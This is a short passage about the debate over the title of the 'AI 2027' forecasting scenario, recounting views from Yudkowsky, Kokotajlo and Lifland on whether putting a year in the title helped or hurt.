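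A title without a year might have done the most to keep readers from taking the scenario as a prediction, but it might also have attracted fewer of them. Yudkowsky thought that the title "AI 2027" would draw attention in 2025 but damage the field's credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the team had held a survey to choose the name, and that in hindsight only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Others doubted that it would have attracted as many readers, or noted that the scenario spends only a few paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like. Lifland said that the team chose to write a scenario partly because a story feels more "pressing or real" than an abstract argument. A year in the title adds to that feeling. The team also put a year in the title of *AI 2040*, although they present that story as a recommendation.
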